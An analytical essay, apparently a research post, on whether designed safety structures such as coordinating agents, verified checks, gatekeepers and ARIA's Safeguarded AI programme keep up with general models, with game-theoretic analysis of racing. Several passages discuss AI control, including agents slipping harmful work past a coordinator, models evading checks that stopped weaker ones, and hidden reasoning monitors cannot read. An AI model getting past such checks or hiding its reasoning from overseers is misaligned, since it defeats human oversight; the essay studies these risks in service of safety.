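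Teams kept a consistent advantage on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, as Shah's model would predict. But the team read about 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote about 11 times as many.

Gao and colleagues also found that teams often fail because one agent gets the hardest part of the task, and dividing up the rest doesn't help it. In one programming task, the other agents raised so many unusual cases that the agent writing the code failed. In a mathematics problem, one of three solvers found the correct answer, 55, but the agent that summarised the round reported only that the solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same solver changed its answer to 28. A single agent with a long memory would still have had access to the first solution.

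A larger experiment, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), explains more about where teams help. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. A centralised team adds a coordinator that checks the work before the results are combined. In a decentralised team, the agents talk to each other directly, and a hybrid team has a coordinator as well as agents that talk directly. Every system had the same instructions, tools and total computation.

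The best result was 80.8% above the single agent's score and the worst was 70.0% below it. The best came from a centralised team doing financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. A gain that large would raise a score from 35% to 63%. Decentralised teams gained 9.2% at web browsing. On a planning game in which each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

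Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set. Suppose a new model raises the single agent's score on financial analysis from 35% to 55%. The team that used to help would then probably lower the score, and its owner would do better to use it on harder work that the new model gets right only 20% of the time. Shah predicted roughly this shift. But teams don't help with every hard task, and no arrangement of agents helped with the planning game.

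The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in scores. The model did, however, correctly predict the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it.

The rule of equal computation also makes the experiment less relevant to safety. A team has to divide a fixed budget among its members, which leaves each with less for its own work, especially when the task requires many tools. That's a fair way to measure the overhead of coordination, but designers who add critics and monitors for safety expect to use extra computation, and a test with a fixed budget can't show how much that would help.

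More agents also bring more overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and coordination overhead dominated in much larger teams. The experiment varied team size rather than model strength, so it can't show whether stronger models would make smaller teams preferable.

One of Kim and colleagues' measurements, of how far mistakes spread, bears more directly on safety. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams, where the coordinator could catch a mistake before combining the results. Checking therefore reduced amplification by about three quarters, but errors still grew, so the coordinator only partly repaired damage that came from dividing the work. These mistakes were also unintentional, and an agent trying to get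 something harmful past the coordinator would be harder to catch.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person needs. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another.

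The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The other setup, the provider adapter, uses features a company designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

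OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move from a list of past moves and a few short notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

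| Model | Without retained reasoning | With retained reasoning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Whether the benefit is shrinking depends on the measure. Across the three OpenAI models, retained reasoning multiplied the score by 2.9, then 1.6, then 1.4. In points, the gap grew and then narrowed, but it had to narrow because no score can exceed 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol also played different games from the others. The standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3% between the two Astra models, which is firmer evidence and suggests that the newer one depends a little less on the adapter.

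With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's score depended much less on reasoning effort. It scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard setup, compared with 98.0% and 98.6% with the adapter. Much of its reasoning on the standard setup apparently went into recovering what it had already worked out. The adapter was also cheaper, and the model used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved both with and without it.

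These results don't support the kind of designed structure that matters for the safety proposals. The adapter has no planner, critic or knowledge of puzzles. It restores the conditions under which OpenAI trained the model, so the gap mainly shows how much worse a model can do without its memory.

The gap does suggest that making a system readable can lower its score. On the standard setup, anyone can read the notes the model carries from one move to the next. With the adapter, the model also carries reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. A designer who insisted on readable memory would have scored about 30 points lower with GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 lower with Gemini 4 Argon. The true loss may be smaller, because OpenAI trains its models to retain their private reasoning, and a model trained to keep good notes might lose less. There may also be better forms of readable memory. Faisal reports that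 Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's first prize for papers by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

A better test of designed structure came in July 2026 with a scaffold called Schema. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against every move so far, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this scaffold. The same model had scored only 38.3% with retained reasoning. Zeng and colleagues reran the games that had gone badly, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. This inflates the score somewhat but can't explain most of the 57-point difference.

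In early September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% without such a scaffold. Shah would expect this order, since the structured system did the hard task first and the general model caught up. But the lead lasted less than two months, which is very little time for a safety design that depends on being ahead.

The general model was also building much of the structure itself. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. When it could run code, it wrote programs that nobody had designed for it: one to find a way through a maze, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

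This is encouraging for guaranteed safe AI, whose proponents hope AI will help write readable world models. But it is far from what they need. The games have a few fixed rules and no people, and the model wrote its programs to win, so the programs could leave out facts that mattered only to someone checking its plans.

### Self-driving cars

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the bitter lesson is quickly proving true of robotics. He points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 41% on the Ember-0 robotics test, where the previous best was 20%. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for the safety proposals, because engineers have to choose between learned driving and designed checks in a machine that can kill people.

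Tesla moved towards end-to-end training in 2024, when it replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city driving with a network trained on video. Wayve, a British company, built its whole approach on end-to-end learning, and hopes one model will drive many kinds of car in cities it was not trained on. Waymo also uses large learned models to perceive the road, predict what others will do and plan a path. But its system produces explicit intermediate descriptions of vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, and a separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it.

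A simple version of such a check needs only school physics. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. The check can reject any plan to keep that speed when something is standing in the lane less than 43.3 metres ahead. It works in the same way whether the planner is a beginner or far better than any person. It does have to know that something is there, and for that it relies on sensors and usually on another learned network, so it can't help when both the planner and the check miss the same pedestrian.

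Waymo's researchers compared the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Tesla's published crash figures have mostly covered cars with a person ready to take over, so they measure the person and the software together.

Even comparable figures would not show which design is safer. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps and operate only in areas the company has prepared. Tesla relies on cameras and lets customers use the software on a much wider range of roads. If Waymo's cars crash less often, the reason could be the sensors, the maps, the choice of roads or the separate check. To measure the check's effect, a company would have to compare the same cars on the same roads with and without it, probably in simulation.

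Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a company's cars are safer than average. Driving in the United States causes roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate. It would have to start counting again after any major change to the software.

### Structure that doesn't raise the score

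Developers rightly drop structure they added for performance once it stops helping. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry whose author had built a lot of extra structure around a model, but the highest-scoring version had all of it turned off.

A safety check can also look useless by that standard. Isolating the quadcopter's camera program with seL4 did not make the quadcopter fly better, and the benefit showed only under attack.

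An invented example shows what happens to such a check as models improve. Suppose a car's planner makes one potentially fatal error per million miles, and a check catches 90% of these errors but also brakes for no reason once every 10,000 miles. Now suppose a better planner makes only one such error per 100 million miles.

| Per billion miles | Older planner | Better planner |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially fatal errors | 1,000 | 10 |
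| Errors the check catches | 900 | 9 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 1 |
| Times the car brakes for no reason | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With the better planner, the check still prevents nine out of ten potentially fatal errors, but it now causes about 11,000 needless stops for each error it catches, up from about 111. A developer who measured only comfort and speed would remove the check, but one who counted deaths would keep it and try to reduce the false alarms.

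However, the check may not keep catching 90% of errors. A better planner will tend to eliminate the obvious errors first, which are the ones a simple check catches most easily. If the check caught only 20% of the errors that remained, it would prevent two per billion miles. On the other hand, a more capable AI can make larger mistakes or cause harm deliberately, and then a single failure might matter more than all the needless stops.

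None of the comparisons of scaffolds, teams or puzzle games measured this kind of benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to give a model an opportunity and a reason to cause harm, then compare the damage with and without the structure, as DARPA did when it handed its hackers the camera program. They would also have to repeat the test with each stronger model, because it may get past a check that stopped a weaker one.

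## Whether competing developers would adopt such designs

Testing a safety check against every new model costs money, and a developer racing its competitors may prefer to spend it on the next model. ARIA, the British research agency that also funds Keystone, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to build the main parts of guaranteed safe AI and get people to use them. The programme has changed so much since 2024 that both critics and proponents of structured design can cite it in their favour.

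### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, organised it so that a different part would try to disprove each of three claims made by sceptics. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists these claims as that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that businesses would buy mainstream AI anyway.

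One group would build the tools, including a proof checker and a language for world models and specifications. A machine-learning team, for which ARIA set aside £18 million, would train general models to write world models, search for proofs and control machines in ways that are easy to verify. Application teams would then use a gatekeeper in a setting such as an electricity grid, a supply chain or a clinical trial.

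Dalrymple quotes Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" to explain why programmers shouldn't write a fixed picture of the world into the language. He wanted a general framework in which people and AI could write many kinds of model. The machine-learning team was supposed to start from existing frontier models. The plan therefore didn't require a specialised AI to beat a general one, but it assumed that extra training for this purpose would be worth its cost.

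Dalrymple's most ambitious aim was for successful demonstrations to create an international consensus, so that companies and governments would use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world could withstand a hostile AI. He used a simple game to work out when this would be in their interest. Two players each choose between mainstream AI and a safe design. A catastrophe scores 0 for both, and a player who wins the race with mainstream AI scores 1 if it turns out well.

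In his main example, mainstream AI causes a catastrophe half the time and the safe design 0.6% of the time. A player with the safe design has only a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival, and losing to mainstream AI that turns out well scores 0.1. The safe design also involves a ten-year period in which it earns about 17% of what mainstream AI would. The average scores are then:

| Own choice | Rival chooses the safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
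|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, if both developers choose mainstream AI, each has an even chance of winning, which gives an expected payoff of 0.55 before accounting for catastrophe. An even chance of catastrophe halves this to about 0.28.

A player who expects the rival to hold back does better by holding back too (0.66 against 0.51). A player who expects the rival to race does better by racing (0.28 against 0.08). If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the safe design is the better choice when

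0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 57%. In this version of the game, players race because they don't trust each other, and an agreement they both believed in would be enough to stop them.

However, the result depends heavily on the 50% chance of catastrophe, which Dalrymple chose to represent ignorance, not as an estimate. At 10%, a player who races against a rival who holds back scores 0.89, so both players race whatever they expect of each other. Each then scores about 0.5, although both could have scored 0.66 by holding back. With his other figures unchanged, a player who puts the chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI below about 34% has no selfish reason to hold back, even if the rival certainly will.

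### How the programme changed

In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) required the team to work in a British non-profit with excellent security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity, and to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. Applicants could use up to 10 pages to answer the technical questions and up to 40 to explain how they would run the organisation.

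ARIA cancelled the award that November, less than two months after the deadline. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants, because general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and Dalrymple quickly agreed.

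ARIA then cut back its work on applications. Nine teams had begun this work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish their first phase but dropped the larger second phase for physical systems such as power grids. On the main page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chatbot. It says this plan assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress proved the assumption wrong.

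Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, and he became a technical adviser. That May, in a new thesis titled *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million to verification tools and made cybersecurity the first application. She also wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

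In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA announced £20 million for the cybersecurity work. Small teams spend six weeks building software and proving its key security properties. A separate team of hackers then attacks it for a week, and the builders spend another week studying the results and choosing a harder target. This approach resembles HACMS, the DARPA programme that protected the quadcopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

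By autumn 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to securing the code on millions of Android devices. On its funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA lists the machine-learning part as cancelled and invites more cybersecurity proposals.

### Two readings of the same changes

Critics argue that general models overtook the specialised effort before it started, and that the gatekeeper was dropped for political reasons. This reading explains why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award, why it gave up on consensus, and why open availability mattered so much. If anyone can download a dangerous model, a gatekeeper around one company's AI gives no protection from everyone else's, as the competition argument predicts.

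Proponents believe that general models can cheaply do the formal verification work that used to require experts. This explains why ARIA moved the money into tools instead of saving it, and why it started with software, where AI already writes proofs well. The budgets support this reading. ARIA expects each team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computation in each eight-week cycle. Over the full 15 months, a project could complete eight cycles and spend £1.6 million on computation, about half of a typical award of £2.5 to £3.5 million. Experts' time used to be the main cost of a proof, and the shift towards computation is in line with Sutton's argument.

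The cancelled team would have adapted general models, not competed with them, so the critics overstate the defeat of the specialised effort. The extra training lost its value, as a workflow built around one model can when the next model arrives. But a better general model makes the language, the specifications and the proof checker more useful.

The proponents' reading can't explain what happened to the gatekeeper. Proofs that take less work to produce should have made gatekeepers easier to adopt, yet Ammann considers agreement on them less likely than it seemed in 2024. ARIA also dropped the large demonstration in a physical industry before anyone had built it. The programme has therefore neither confirmed nor disproved the sceptics' claim that businesses would buy mainstream AI anyway.

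The new goal does have one advantage over the old one, in that it can be pursued without anyone else's consent. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Such a firewall would protect its owner from attackers, whichever AI they used, so the premise that a safe design protects people only from systems built to that design doesn't apply to it.

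But the protection is much narrower than a gatekeeper's. ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception, or compromised suppliers, so even perfect software would leave most of the cost. A firewall also can't detect whether a water company's own AI has proposed a harmful plan.

### Why leading developers keep to the current recipe

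Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies put all their attention into small changes to current methods because they are focused on surviving fierce competition, not because they have bad intentions. He said they have enough money to try Scientist AI, but that it would also take people, new code and, above all, attention.

Wiblin was sceptical because if Scientist AI were likely to be more capable as well as more honest, companies should already be investing in it. Bengio answered that companies didn't really understand the design because he had not yet published the mathematics. That was a fair answer in April 2026, but he published the mathematics that July, so continued lack of interest will be stronger evidence for Wiblin's view.

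Wiblin also suggested that a leading company would fall behind if it moved 20% of its staff to a new design and the design failed, while a company that was already losing might bet on it in the hope of overtaking everyone. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company that might do it. LeCun's AMI Labs has made roughly this kind of bet, though as a new company it had no existing product to neglect.

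Bengio is promoting an alternative, so he is not neutral. But Dalrymple's game supports the same conclusion, because even a player who thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not will race if the rival seems likely to race. A company could therefore keep racing even if many of its employees doubted that its strongest models were safe. These employees would not necessarily want structured designs either, since they might only want more time to fix the models they have.

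A company in that position could keep its strongest models for internal use. This wouldn't end the race, since the company could still use them to develop the next ones. Bengio thinks AI companies are on course to design new models using AI they can't trust, and his most urgent request to them is not to do this.

### What could change the incentives

Assurance that takes less work would help by shortening the delay. The table below uses Dalrymple's game and changes only the number of years for which the safe design earns less. Two players who trust each other will both hold back if the chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI is above the figure in the middle column. The last column assumes that chance is 50% and shows how confident a player must be that the rival will hold back before holding back too.

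| Years of lower earnings | Chance of catastrophe needed | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 57% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 9% | 32% |

A shorter delay therefore makes restraint attractive to players who are less worried about AI and less trusting of each other. It isn't clear how much AI-written proofs would shorten the delay, because people would still have to measure the world and decide what to specify. Even with a two-year delay, each player would need some confidence in its rival.

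Developers may adopt some of the tools out of self-interest. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want difficult new tasks for training, and a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to game than ordinary software tests. ARIA therefore plans to release its tools as open source. Anthropic's proofs about 123 software libraries show that a leading developer will put serious effort into verification. But a company can train a model on proofs without using a proof checker to block any of the model's actions, and the training may only give the company a more capable model to compete with.

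Liability would make companies pay for harm that they can otherwise leave to other people. Suppose an unverified AI controller saves a water company £2 million a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing £500 million of damage. A verified controller saves only £1.5 million a year but has a 0.01% chance of causing the same damage. If the company has to pay for all the damage, it loses an average of £3 million a year with the unverified controller and gains £1.45 million with the verified one. But if the company could pay no more than £20 million before going bankrupt, it would gain more with the unverified controller, an average of £1.8 million a year compared with about £1.5 million.

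Liability works well for accidents that a company can afford, but badly for catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents, because the insurer would have to judge the risk in advance and could charge less for a verified system. But insurance would do little about a catastrophe that left nobody alive to pay or receive compensation.

Buyers can also insist on assurance. In 2024 Dalrymple looked for industries where unreliability was already keeping AI out, and contrasted them with entertainment, advertising and sales, where reliability matters less. ARIA now calls adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users the ultimate test of the cybersecurity work. One of its teams interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out what such buyers want.

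Governments can pay for assurance as well. Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that Britain is putting more than twice the budget of Safeguarded AI into AI cyber defence. If some of that money goes to verified software, it could create a market that outlasts ARIA's programme.

However, buyers can set requirements only for the products they buy. A grid operator could demand a proof for every command an AI sends to grid equipment, and the AI's developer could meet that demand with one product while training its next frontier model as before. Demand from infrastructure operators will therefore probably do more to protect infrastructure than to change how companies build their most powerful models.

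Rules could lead more developers to adopt such designs. Pressure on governments to regulate has grown since models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In November 2026 the House of Commons business committee proposed rules in *Guardrails for growth*. The committee can only make recommendations, so the government would have to act on them before they affected any developer.

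Whether a rule favours structured designs depends on the evidence it requires. If developers only have to run tests and report the results, they can comply without changing how they build their models. A rule might instead require an operator to show, with 95% confidence, that its AI causes a dangerous failure less than once in a million uses. Testing alone would then take about three million uses in a row without a failure, and the operator might have to start again after every update. Where people can specify the failure precisely, such as chlorine above a fixed limit, a proof could well take less work. A rule would also have to cover models that companies use internally, or a developer could avoid it by not releasing the model.

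### Losing a race and failing to work

A design that would lose out in unregulated competition may still work well. Catalytic converters made cars more expensive and no faster, so a manufacturer that fitted them voluntarily would have been at a disadvantage. They became standard because governments set limits on exhaust fumes. If the competition argument is the only objection to gatekeepers, it supports similar rules for AI and gives engineers no reason to stop developing gatekeepers. Such rules wouldn't answer the relocation argument, because requiring everyone to use a gatekeeper won't help if it can't recognise a harmful plan.

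The natural objection is that a rule in only some countries would not end the race. Clean cars improve a city's air whatever people drive in other countries, but a country with safe AI could still suffer from a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Its developers might also lose to foreign rivals, and the rule would then have left the most powerful AI with less careful developers.

Dalrymple's game suggests that whether an unregulated developer adopts a safe design depends on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. Suppose a law makes one player choose the safe design, and an unregulated rival can see that it has. If the rival puts the chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI at 50%, it does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 0.66 instead of 0.51 for racing, because the law has removed its main reason to race, which was fear of losing. If the rival puts the chance at 10%, it races for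 a payoff of 0.89, and the regulated player gets only 0.12 when it could have had about 0.5 by racing too. For countries considering such a law, persuading rivals that the danger is real may therefore matter as much as the law itself.

The game has only two players, and a single unworried rival could keep a real race going. But partial rules can reach beyond a country's borders, since a foreign company selling controllers to British water companies would have to meet British requirements. This works for products but does very little about models that a foreign company trains for its own use.

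Bengio wants to begin with a group of countries, probably democracies, and eventually include the whole world. They would promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. Sharing would make the treaty fair and losing the race less frightening. If the score for losing to mainstream AI that turned out well rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in Dalrymple's game, a player would need only 41% confidence in the rival before holding back, down from 57%. But the loser would have to trust the winner to share, and a country that had just broken its promise about safety might also break its promise to share.
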